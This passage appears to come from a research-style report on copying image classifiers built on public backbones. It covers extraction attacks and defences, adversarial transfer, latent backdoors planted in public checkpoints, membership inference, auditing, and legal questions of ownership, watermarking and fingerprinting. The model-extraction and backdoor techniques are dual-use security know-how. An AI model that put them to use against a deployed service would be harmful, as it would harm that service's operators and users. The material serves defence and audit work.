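These results are less informative about a private head on a frozen backbone, because depth is no obstacle when the attacker can compute the head's inputs with the public weights and has only one layer to recover. Noise would still be a serious problem, since the attack on EfficientNet-B0 recovered only a third of the first layer even though its inputs were known exactly. If the device returns full probabilities, solving for the head with a few thousand queries is much easier than collecting millions of power traces. Physical measurement makes more sense against a device that returns only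 labels.

### Giving customers less information

Secure hardware and encryption protect the head's weights, but the service must still answer queries. The simplest further defence is to return less information per query. Returning only labels blocks the exact solution but, as described earlier, does not stop a copier from training a surrogate.

Milder restrictions on a classifier's output give less protection. In *ES Attack* (2020), which trains surrogates on generated images, rounding the probabilities lowered a CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy from 80.8 to 80.3 percent, and returning only the top few classes lowered it to 69.6 percent. For handwritten digits, the surrogate's accuracy was higher under both restrictions.

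*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a proposal for proving who trained a model, points out that restricting a model's answers makes it less useful, which hurts honest customers. A food diary may need only the name of the dish, but a doctor using a skin-lesion classifier needs to know whether the second most likely diagnosis is cancer.

An operator can instead return altered probabilities, chosen to mislead anyone who trains on them. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on CIFAR-10. The first three methods in the table could change each list of probabilities by a total of up to 1, out of a possible 2. The two surrogate columns come from different attacks with different numbers of queries, so methods can be compared fairly only within a column.

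| Defence | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on labels | Accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| Random changes | 84.3% | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| P-poison | 78.1% | 84.1% | 94.6% |
| GRAD | 79.3% | 84.3% | 94.7% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 71.0% | 95.5% |

P-poison and GRAD alter the returned probabilities in ways chosen to disrupt the surrogate's training. They lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 8 or 9 points when the copier used the probabilities, but by less than one point when the copier used only labels. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that if a defence keeps the top class correct for honest customers, a copier can keep that class and discard the altered probabilities. Honest customers still get the right dish, but with a misleading probability, which the accuracy figures don't show.

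*QUEEN* (2024), another defence of this kind, states a limit on how closely any method can reconstruct the original probabilities from the altered ones. This helps against someone trying to solve for the head, but gives no comparable protection against a copier who ignores the probabilities and trains on the labels.

### Limiting the number of queries

A rate limit is less effective when the backbone is public, because copying the model takes fewer queries. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, one customer would need three weeks to send the 2,049 photographs that determine the food service's head. Someone with 20 accounts would need just over a day. The same limit would make the service useless to a restaurant chain that sorts thousands of photographs every day.

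Query limits are more effective if the service returns only labels, because the copier then needs far more answers. Sending 60,000 queries, as in the *Knockoff Nets* experiments, would take one account about 20 months, or 20 accounts about one month. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) suggests requiring a customer's computer to do some work to obtain answers. Using extra accounts doesn't avoid this work, but a copier with plenty of computing power may be willing to do it.

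### Detecting unusual queries

Operators can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. The best-known method, from *PRADA* (2018), measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier ones. It assumes that these distances follow a bell curve for an honest customer, and raises an alarm when they don't. It is suited to detecting attacks that make many small changes to a few starting pictures, because these attacks produce clusters of unusually similar queries.

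A copier who knows about PRADA can restore the bell curve by adding dummy queries. In a test on a traffic-sign classifier, hiding 6,680 attack queries took 41,160 dummies, or about seven times as many queries in total. Other copiers don't need dummies. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA does not reliably detect attacks that use natural photographs, such as *Knockoff Nets*. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 digits generated for its attack and was too slow for a commercial service.

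Atli and colleagues' detector flags pictures based on their content, so it would probably miss a rival who sends food photographs to the food classifier. A stricter version would block more honest customers whose pictures are unusual.

Statistics sets a limit on all detectors of this kind. Let a be the share of copiers a detector flags and b the share of honest customers it flags by mistake. Then

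a − b ≤ TV(C, H)

where C and H are the distributions of everything that copiers and honest customers send, including how many queries and when. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If copiers behave exactly like customers, any detector that catches half of them also blocks half of the customers.

For n independent queries, the distance is at most n times the distance for one query. Suppose a rival's food photographs are so ordinary that the distance per query is 0.0001. The distance over 2,049 queries is then at most about 0.205, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of customers can catch at most 21.5 percent of such rivals. The distance for a real service is hard to know, but the calculation shows why short attacks are difficult to detect. A rival with its own food app could come close to this distance by forwarding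 its users' photographs through many accounts.

### Confusing the copier with several models

MISLEADER, which had the best results in the table of altered answers, doesn't try to tell copiers from customers. It replaces the target with three networks of different designs and returns the average of their probabilities. The operator trains each one against a simulated copier, reducing

L(target, defence) − λ × L(surrogate, defence)

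where L measures how much two models' answers differ. The first term, calculated on ordinary training pictures, keeps the new network close to the original. The second, calculated on cropped, rotated and recoloured versions, rewards it for giving answers that the simulated surrogate fails to reproduce. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims.

The defence cut accuracy by 47 points for a surrogate trained on probabilities and by 14 points for one trained on labels. Honest users got slightly better answers than before, probably because averaging several networks reduces errors. But the operator has to train and run three networks, and Cheng and colleagues leave the study of copiers who adapt to the defence for future work. In their tests on single networks, surrogates did best when they shared the defended model's architecture, so an informed copier might train three matching networks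 and average them too.

Most of these experiments also used generated images and 8 to 20 million queries for CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues report that their method also beat earlier defences against *Knockoff Nets*, often by more than 5 points. That advantage could be smaller against a rival with good food photographs and a strong public checkpoint.

For the food service, adopting MISLEADER would mean replacing a frozen ResNet-50 with three fully trained networks. The exact solution would no longer work, because the answers would not be linear in any public network's features. But the operator would need enough labelled photographs to train all three networks, and would lose most of the savings from using a public backbone. Retraining the backbone to hide it from fingerprinting has similar drawbacks. Watermarks usually take fewer resources, but they only help to prove copying after it has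 happened.

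## What a matching copy means for security

Errors that someone finds on a copy of the food service may also occur on the service itself. The copy may also help someone work out whose photographs were used in training. A fault in the public checkpoint may be present in every classifier built on it, whether or not anyone makes a copy. Researchers can also use this knowledge to protect people, for example by warning operators about a faulty checkpoint.

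### Why errors carry over

An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong label, such as "pho", while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An adversarial example transfers if it was made on one model and also misleads another. Transfer worries operators because an attacker can do all the searching on a surrogate model they run themselves, where the operator's rate limits and query detectors have no effect.

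A functionally equivalent surrogate gives perfect transfer. For less exact copies, the argument depends on the margin m(x), which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. A small alteration d changes the margin by about

∇m(x) · d

where ∇m(x) lists how quickly the margin changes with each pixel. The most damaging small alteration of a given size points directly against this list. If an attacker uses the surrogate's list instead of the target's, the damage shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two. With a cosine of 0.5, the alteration does half as much damage as the best one of the same size.

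A copy can be good at naming dishes in ordinary photographs and still be a poor guide to the service's adversarial examples. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment described earlier, surrogates agreed with the target far less often on pictures altered to mislead the target than on ordinary ones.

### Attacks through a shared backbone

With a frozen backbone, an attacker may not need a copy of the head, because any head gives the same label to images with the same features. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Wang, Yao and colleagues altered photographs so that a public network gave them nearly the same internal values as a photograph from another class. They tested this on four classifiers they had built, using 1,000 pairs of images for each.

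| Target | Public network | Layers retrained | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 people's irises | VGG16 | last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50 | all 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Attack success falls as the operator retrains more layers, but the tasks, networks and permitted alterations also differ between rows, so retraining may not explain the whole fall. The iris classifier was unusually sensitive to noise. Untargeted attacks on it succeeded almost every time, even when the researchers matched the wrong layer, so the 100 percent success rate against it is weak evidence about the shared backbone.

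In a separate test, Wang and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples against the public networks' own classes and sent them to the four private classifiers. Fewer than 0.3 percent caused an error. The private classifiers had kept the public networks' features but not the boundaries between the public classes.

The researchers then followed tutorials for Google's, Microsoft's and PyTorch's tools and attacked the classifiers they had built. With frozen backbones, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5, 99.4 and 88.0 percent of the time, respectively. The PyTorch classifier only tells ants from bees, so any misclassification counts as a successful targeted attack. Retraining all its layers lowered the success rate only to 87.4 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the short, gentle training had hardly changed the weights.

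They did not attack any customer's classifier, and they shared their findings with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication.

Operators with few photographs have good reason to freeze the backbone, even though that is the most exposed arrangement. When the researchers cut the face classifier's training set from 90 to 50 photographs per person, a frozen backbone still gave 97.69 percent accuracy. Retraining two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1 percent.

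The retraining that hides a backbone from fingerprinting also gives some protection against attacks that use a matching copy. On the face classifier, it cut the success rate of targeted attacks, where the attacker tries to pass as a chosen person, from 92.6 to 30.87 percent. Untargeted attacks, where the attacker only tries to avoid being recognised, still succeeded 91.45 percent of the time. The retraining also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.55 to 95.69 percent.

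### Weaker transfer to commercial services

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports an early attack on commercial classifiers that used adversarial examples made with a surrogate model. After only 800 queries to train the surrogate, the error rate on these examples was 96.19 percent for a classifier from Amazon and 88.94 percent for one from Google.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found much lower rates on four commercial image services. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm, each on 200 photographs, for both object recognition and gender classification. The table gives average results for object recognition with ResNet surrogates.

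| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The second figure can exceed the first because these services return several labels per picture, so a right and a wrong one can appear together. The researchers had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct, and they advise against ranking the services by these results. The first column also includes any photographs that a service would have mislabelled without the alteration.

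Some of the errors may come from damage to the picture rather than from a weakness shared with the surrogate. Mao and colleagues also tried adding strong random speckle to pictures, keeping only patterns that misled a surrogate. These patterns caused errors on 16.5 percent of pictures at AWS and 39.1 percent at Google, more than many of the purpose-built attacks did.

One of six conclusions from earlier laboratory work held on the commercial services, two held partly and three failed. For example, simpler surrogates were not reliably better, and no family of networks stood out. Pretraining made surrogates about 5 percent more accurate, but it lowered the rate of untargeted errors on objects by about two percentage points and slightly raised the rate of matching errors. Mao and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to define "similarity" between a surrogate and its target in a way that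 predicts transfer.

Their study tests a different situation from the work on frozen backbones, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Its surrogates learned from public labels, not from the services' answers, and the researchers did not know which backbones the services used. The low rates therefore apply to unmatched surrogates, while the high rates of 2018 came from using matched backbones only against classifiers that the 2018 researchers had built themselves. Neither study measures how well a matched copy works against someone else's live service.

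### Current backbones

Vision transformers have the same weakness when operators leave them unchanged. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images to disrupt a public backbone's features as much as possible, without using any head. They then tested the images on classifiers that used that backbone to sort images into ten easily distinguished classes. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the altered images.

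| Public backbone | Left unchanged | Adapted with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It gave little protection, while full fine-tuning blocked most of the attack.

Knowing the private head hardly helped the attacker. In another test by Pulfer and colleagues, on a small DINOv2 backbone, attacks that ignored the head reduced accuracy to between 0.1 and 7.9 percent, and an attack that used the head reduced it to zero. Someone who only wants the food service to fail can therefore stop after identifying its frozen backbone.

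Attack images made for one backbone seldom misled classifiers built on another, and transfer was inconsistent even between different sizes of the same model. The researchers also say that resizing or flipping an image can defeat the attack, so an attacker would need to know the preprocessing as well as the backbone.

Some of the evidence on fine-tuning is less reassuring. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that attacks using only the public backbone were nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the target, regardless of how the operator had tuned it. This may be because the thesis's fine-tuned models stayed closer to their public versions than those of Pulfer and colleagues did. The ant-and-bee classifier apparently stayed close to its public version too.

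Research on CLIP also suggests that the choice of backbone affects how well an attack transfers. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested adversarial examples on nine CLIP models that the attack had not used, and found that success depended mainly on which models served as surrogates. *VEAttack* (2025) found that backbones taken from two large vision-language models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, were poor surrogates for other models. The features of these backbones had moved far from those of standard CLIP, perhaps because developers had adapted the backbones so heavily.

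*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarial examples made on ordinary CLIP transferred poorly to hardened backbones, which are trained to resist attacks, but that examples made on one hardened backbone transferred better to others. An operator who switches to a popular hardened checkpoint is safer from attacks made on ordinary CLIP, but may still share weaknesses with everyone else who uses that checkpoint.

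### Faults planted in a public checkpoint

The errors described so far are accidental, but someone can also plant a fault in a checkpoint before publishing it. A conventional backdoor links a trigger, such as a small sticker, to one of the model's classes. Replacing the head removes that class and usually breaks the link.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a "latent" backdoor that avoids this problem by linking the trigger to features. Suppose a published backbone gives any picture containing a certain sticker the features of ramen, although "ramen" is not among its classes. Nobody can find the fault by checking the public model's labels. If the food service then trains a head on this backbone, the head learns to label those features as ramen, so it also labels a salad with the sticker beside it as ramen. The operator thus activates the backdoor unknowingly, even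 with clean training data.

In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the trigger worked at least 96.6 percent of the time, and the attacker needed no more than 50 pictures of the chosen class. With one picture, average success ranged from 46.6 percent for digits to 92.4 percent for faces. Yao and colleagues describe the infected classifiers as comparable in accuracy to clean ones. This is true of three tasks, but the infected face classifier scored 91.8 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for the clean one. An operator would notice the gap only by also training a classifier on a clean backbone.

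Whether a backdoor survives depends on which layers the operator retrains. The researchers planted one in layer 14 of the 16-layer face network. It still worked when the operator retrained only later layers, but its success rate fell to zero once the operator also retrained any earlier layer. Other defences worked less well. Blurring every picture enough to cut the trigger's success rate below 20 percent also reduced the classifier's accuracy to under 65 percent, and an existing detection tool failed to reconstruct the trigger.

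The fall to zero is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one kind of backdoor. Yao and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could plant the backdoor in an earlier layer, forcing the operator to retrain more of the network. They varied which layers the operator retrained but not how far the weights moved, so light fine-tuning of every layer may offer less protection. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier study of maliciously altered public models, reports that its attacks worked under various tuning strategies, so an operator cannot assume that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor.

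### Clues about the training photographs

Membership inference tries to determine whether particular data were used to train a model. In *FaceLeaks*, Liew and Takahashi (2020) tested whether a private face classifier reveals who was in the training set of its backbone. They trained the backbone on photographs from a set of 8,631 people, froze it, and added a head for 20 other people. They then sent the system 50 photographs each of 200 people from the backbone's training set and 200 people outside it.

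Single photographs revealed almost nothing about whether a person was in the training set. Comparing all 50 of a person's photographs worked better, because training affects how closely a person's features cluster. The results below give the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen person from the training set above a randomly chosen outsider, which would be 0.5 with guessing.

| What the service returns | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
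|---|---|
| The backbone's features | 0.71 |
| A similarity score for two faces | 0.68 |
| Probabilities for the 20 people | 0.62 |

Liew and Takahashi queried the classifiers directly and did not make copies. Their figures still suggest that an outsider who identifies a frozen backbone gains access to the features themselves and can run unlimited tests in private. This matters only if the checkpoint's publisher has kept the training photographs secret. If the backbone was trained on ImageNet, anyone can look them up.

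An attacker can also use a copy for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular photograph was in the operator's training set. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) studies this attack against models that operators have adapted from public ones. A copy that returns the service's exact probabilities gives an attacker no new kind of information, but it removes the limit on queries. An approximate copy is less reliable for this attack because the evidence may be only slightly higher confidence on training photographs, and a copy trained on other images may not reproduce that difference.

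Liew and Takahashi also propose that people could use the method to check whether a company has trained on their faces without consent. With an AUC of 0.62, it would rank the wrong person higher in 38 of 100 pairs in which only one person's face was used for training. A result from this method could justify asking the company whether it used someone's face, but not accusing it of doing so.

### Warning operators about a faulty checkpoint

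A researcher who finds a backdoor or another serious fault in a public checkpoint may want to know which services depend on it. To find out, the researcher needs to identify each service's backbone but doesn't need to copy its head. If there are few candidate backbones and the service's backbone is frozen, a few hundred queries that return only top-1 labels may be enough.

Fingerprinting can identify the wrong version of a checkpoint. The method of Chen and colleagues, for example, often confused clean backbones with backdoored copies. Even a correct match does not prove that the private classifier still has the public checkpoint's flaws. In one experiment, a fully fine-tuned classifier kept 92.4 percent accuracy under attack, while a test of the public DINOv2 checkpoint would have predicted 0.2 percent. Testing only the public checkpoint can also miss errors introduced by fine-tuning.

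A warning should therefore include what the operator should check. Comparing the deployed weights directly with the faulty file is far more reliable than any test from outside. The checkpoint's publisher can also post a notice for everyone who downloaded it, without anyone probing private services. An operator who can't replace the backbone may be able to harden it during fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) takes this approach for developers who have no control over the original training.

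Researchers can also use a copy to look for adversarial examples without sending many queries to the live service, but they still have to confirm each example on the service. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found it almost impossible to predict whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model. Likewise, finding no errors on an approximate copy is weak evidence that the service is safe.

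### Auditing a service from outside

An auditor who wants to know how often a skin-lesion classifier fails on dark skin can send it labelled photographs and count the errors. This requires only top-1 labels and enough permitted queries, and it tests the service itself rather than a copy. A copy is useful when queries are limited, when the auditor wants to test thousands of variations of each picture, or when the operator may change the model before the audit is finished.

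How much the auditor can trust the copy depends on how they made it. If the service returns full probabilities and the auditor can solve for the classifier's head, the copy should match the service almost exactly.

A surrogate trained on labels can badly misrepresent how the service treats a small group. Suppose it agrees with the service on 96 percent of all test photographs, and one photograph in ten shows dark skin. If all the disagreements fall in that tenth, the surrogate differs from the service on 40 percent of the photographs of dark skin. An audit of the surrogate could then miss a real disparity or report one that the service doesn't have. The auditor needs to measure fidelity within each group, using queries reserved for that purpose.

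### Reproducing a disputed decision

A patient may want to know why the classifier called a lesion harmless last March. This is the most demanding use of a copy because the copy has to be right about one particular image, not just on average. The investigator needs the original image file, the preprocessing and the version of the model that was running at the time. A copy made after an update may match the newer version instead.

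Close decisions are the hardest to reproduce. If the service gives "harmless" a probability of 0.51 and "suspicious" 0.49, the logarithm of their ratio is only 0.04. An error of 0.05 in the copy's log-ratio, which rounding or a different image decoder might cause, is enough to reverse the label. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the log-ratio is about 2.9, and the same error does not change the label.

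A copy can give the same label as the service for a different reason. It might call a lesion harmless because of its colour when the service relied on its outline, and an explanation based on the copy would then mislead a patient. The best evidence of what the service did is the operator's own record of the file, the model version and the scores. Without that record, an investigator can resubmit the original file to the service, if the operator still runs the same version, and use the copy to choose which changes to the image to test on it.

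## Who owns what, and how copying is proved

A competitor might launch an app that recognises the same 101 dishes as the food service and makes many of the same mistakes. To win a case, the food service's operator has to show that it has rights in what the competitor took, and that the competitor took it. Both are difficult to show when the classifier is built from public parts, because the operator doesn't own most of the model and other companies may have built on the same parts. The rules below are mainly those of the United States and the European Union, whose legislators wrote most of them without neural networks in mind.

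### Rights in each part of the service

| Part | Copyright | Trade secret | Licence or contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Unsettled | None, since anyone can download them | The publisher's licence |
| Private weights | Unsettled | Yes, if the operator guards them | Terms of service, staff confidentiality |
| Training photographs | Usually the photographers' | Possible for an unpublished collection and its labels | Licences from photographers or users |
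| Code | Yes, for the text but not for what it does | Yes, if unpublished | Open-source licences on borrowed code |
| Choice of checkpoint | None | Possible, until someone identifies it | Staff confidentiality |
| Answers | Probably none in a dish name and a number | Weak for single answers | Terms of service |

Copyright protects original expression by a human author, and it is unclear whether trained weights qualify. Engineers choose the photographs, labels and training settings, and US law protects computer programs, which both support the case for protection. But nobody chooses the individual numbers, and US copyright excludes processes and methods of operation. The US Copyright Office insisted on human authorship in its January 2025 report on copyrightability, but the report covers the output of generative AI, not weights.

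The case against copyright is especially strong for a head like the food service's. Training a single layer on frozen features, with the usual penalty on large weights, has one best solution. Two engineers with the same photographs, labels and settings would arrive at almost the same 206,949 numbers, which leaves little room for creative choice. The EU's separate database right also fits poorly, because it covers collections of independent items and a single weight means nothing without the others.

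Even if copyright clearly protected weights, it would not stop every copier. A former employee who takes the weight file copies the weights themselves, but a competitor who trains a surrogate model on the service's outputs ends up with different weights.

Courts have begun to consider whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The same month, a Munich court ruled that a language model contained song lyrics it had memorised. Neither ruling decided who owns the weights.

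### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Trade secret law suits private weights better than copyright because it does not require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 has a similar definition.

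Both laws allow some reverse engineering. The US Act excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means". Article 3 of the directive allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A recital adds that a contract can restrict this freedom, so an enforceable ban in the terms of service could make the same testing unlawful in the EU. US law is less clear. The Act treats breach of a duty of secrecy as improper, but a customer who agrees not to copy a service hasn't necessarily agreed to keep anything secret.

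It is also uncertain whether sending thousands of queries to a website counts as reverse engineering. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court considered a bot that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that free access to each quote did not automatically make it proper to take so many that they amounted to the secret database behind them. The operator could make the same argument about 2,049 answers that together determine the classifier's head. A competitor would reply that the bot collected stored entries, whereas solving for a head is reverse engineering because it works out how a product behaves.

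The operator has a stronger case if the service returns only labels, because this makes the head harder to recover and helps show that the operator tried to protect it. If the service returns full probabilities, the queries needed to solve for the head cost about $2 to $4 at the prices quoted earlier, and a competitor can argue that the head was readily discoverable.

### Terms of service

An operator can sue for breach of contract without settling who owns the weights. The EU's highest court held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) that a website's contract terms could restrict the use of data that neither copyright nor the database right protected. US courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides such terms. A contract also binds only those who accept it, so someone who buys a finished copy from a customer may not have broken any promise to the operator.

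In the EU, Directive 2009/24 voids contract terms that stop the lawful user of a copy of a program from observing, studying or testing how it works. This helps someone studying an app on their own phone more than the customer of a website, who has no copy. Whether the weights inside an app count as part of the program is also unsettled.

### Duties the operator may be breaching

The operator is itself using someone else's weights. Meta published the vision transformer MAE under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. It first released DINOv2 on similar terms in April 2023, then switched it that August to the Apache licence, which allows commercial use. Even permissive licences usually require anyone who distributes the files to include the licence and copyright notices. Putting the weights in a phone app counts as distribution, but running them on the company's own server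 generally doesn't. If the required notice names the checkpoint, including it reveals which checkpoint the app uses.

Training data can bring further conditions. ImageNet's download terms limit its use to non-commercial research and education, and torchvision's developers warn that pretrained models may carry terms derived from the datasets used to train them. Whether these terms bind someone who downloads only the weights is unsettled.

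Operators may not know which licences apply. A permissive licence on a fine-tuned model doesn't remove a non-commercial condition on its ancestor, and the ancestor is often unrecorded. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing the ancestry of language models, cites an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

Uncertainty over whether copyright covers weights puts an operator in an awkward position if its backbone is licensed only for non-commercial use. If weights have no copyright, the publisher may have little basis for enforcing its licence, but the operator can't claim copyright in the head it trained either. If the operator persuades a court that weights do have copyright, it strengthens the publisher's case against the operator. The operator's breach of the licence would not by itself give a competitor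 permission to copy.

### Does copying take the operator's property?

If an operator deploys a public checkpoint unchanged, a competitor who identifies the checkpoint and downloads it from its publisher takes little or none of the operator's property. The operator may still have rights in its own code, and a contract claim if the competitor broke the terms of service while identifying the model.

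If the backbone was frozen, the operator's claim can only cover the head and the surrounding code. Taking the head's file from the operator's server is misappropriation if the head is a trade secret, but calculating the same weights from the classifier's public outputs may be lawful reverse engineering. Comparing the two finished classifiers may not show which method the competitor used.

An operator who has fine-tuned the whole network has a strong claim against a competitor who took the weights file. The claim is weaker against a competitor who trained a surrogate, because that competitor took only the classifier's outputs. In that case, the operator's best argument is probably based on the contract.

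Language-model companies are having a similar dispute over distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in July talks.

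Training a surrogate on a classifier's answers is technically much like training one on a language model's answers. But a language model returns long passages of text, which may raise copyright questions that a classifier's label, such as the name of a dish, does not. Even in the more prominent dispute over language models, the clearest objection is based on contract rather than ownership.

### Watermarks

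A watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner deliberately trains into a model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version, in which the owner takes images unrelated to the task, gives each a random wrong label and trains the model on them as well as the real data. The food service's classifier might learn to call one abstract painting "gyoza" and another "pho". To test a suspect model, a judge sends it the images and checks whether the share that gets the owner's labels exceeds a threshold.

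A watermark in the food service's head would survive the exact solution described earlier, because that solution also reproduces the service's outputs on the abstract paintings. But there is no reason to expect a trained surrogate to reproduce the paintings' labels if its training data never included them or anything like them.

*Holmes* tested six watermarks, using a public CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 as the target. Five identified a direct copy and three identified a copy after further fine-tuning, but none identified a new model distilled from the target's outputs. All six also failed to identify a distilled model in a second test on ImageNet classes.

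Pretraining can prevent a watermark from forming. MOVE, one of the six, repaints a tenth of the training pictures in a particular artistic style without changing their labels. In a separate experiment, a ResNet18 trained from scratch learned to classify 88 percent of the repainted pictures correctly, and MOVE's ownership test recognised a copy of it. A ResNet18 that started from ImageNet weights classified only 18 percent correctly, and the ownership test failed even on an exact copy.

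DAWN, another scheme that Liu and colleagues examine, puts the watermark in the service's answers. It uses a secret key to return wrong labels for a small fraction of queries, so a copier trains on the watermark without knowing it. Honest customers also get some wrong answers. If the service has a single-layer head and returns full probabilities, the altered answers would not fit the same linear equations as the rest, so a copier who collected extra photographs could probably find and discard them.

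### Ownership fingerprints

An owner can fingerprint a model without changing it. In one method that Liu and colleagues describe, the owner trains several surrogates of the model and several independent models, then searches for altered images that get a chosen wrong label from the original and its surrogates but not from the independent models. A suspect model that gives many of those wrong labels is probably a copy.

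The final decision may combine many such tests. Geng and colleagues check whether a suspect matches enough images within each group of related fingerprint images, then whether it matches enough groups. This reduces the influence of any one group, but the method relies on independently trained models behaving differently from the original.

These fingerprints can fail when a copier moves the model to a new task. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* tested *IPGuard*, the boundary-based fingerprint described earlier, on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 classifiers fine-tuned successively on different datasets. *IPGuard* identified at most 20 percent of true descendants and wrongly flagged 11 to 20 percent of other models as descendants, so it could barely tell the two groups apart in these tests.

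### Dataset inference

Dataset inference is a way to check a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A model tends to be slightly more certain about pictures it was trained on, so they lie farther from its class boundaries. The owner measures these distances in its own model for its private photographs and for public ones, then trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. If the suspect model also shows a clear difference between the groups, the owner concludes that it was trained on the private photographs, either directly or through the owner's model.

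*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) applies dataset inference to backbones without a classification head. Training on a picture has only a small effect on its features, so the method models the distribution of features for part of the training set, then tests whether the remaining training pictures fit that distribution better than unseen ones.

Dataset inference can wrongly identify a model as stolen because similar training data can leave similar traces. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) split CIFAR-10 into random halves and trained one model on each. Dataset inference identified the second model as stolen with high confidence, although the two had no training pictures in common. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found the same kind of error. If two food companies bought different photographs from the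 same supplier, one company's model could be wrongly identified as a copy of the other's.

In the CIFAR-10 test in *Holmes*, dataset inference wrongly flagged an independently fine-tuned CLIP model as a copy, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹, and missed two surrogates trained on the target's outputs for other pictures. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Such a low value indicates that the suspect model treated the two groups of pictures differently, but copying is only one possible reason.

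### The common-ancestor problem

Two companies that independently fine-tune the same public checkpoint can also end up with models so similar that one seems to have copied the other. Suppose the checkpoint's weights are a vector of length 1, and the operator's training adds a change of length 0.1. An honest competitor starts from the same checkpoint and adds its own change of length 0.1, while a copier starts from the operator's model and adds a further change of length 0.1. If all these changes are at right angles to one another and to the original weights, the cosine similarity to the operator's model is about 0.990 for the competitor's model and 0.995 for the copier's.

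| What the comparison uses | Honest competitor | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Changes from the public checkpoint | 0 | 0.71 |

Both models look almost identical to the operator's model until the investigator subtracts the public checkpoint's weights. This requires the competitor's weights, which the operator may be able to get only through a court.

Evidence from language models supports the assumption that separate training runs move in different directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 176 language models in 16 families and found that the changes from a parent model to two of its descendants had an average cosine of 0.023. Two food classifiers trained on similar photographs might move in more similar directions, so an investigator should train control models to check.

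Li and colleagues also use a third related model to work out which of two models came first. The directions from a parent to its children are unrelated, while the directions from one child to the parent and to another child are roughly the same, because reaching either one means undoing the first child's training. Using one third model, they correctly identified the parent in 95.3 percent of known parent–child pairs among the language models.

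Telling siblings from parent and child, which is the issue in the food dispute, was harder. The method's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across the two kinds of pair, was 82.4 percent for language models and about 80 percent for image generators and models that combine images and text. Guessing would give 50 percent. Most parents in these tests were the original public models, whereas the operator's model is already a descendant. Li and colleagues tested only five longer lines of descent, all of them fine-tuned language models, and put all five in the right order. They did not test image classifiers.

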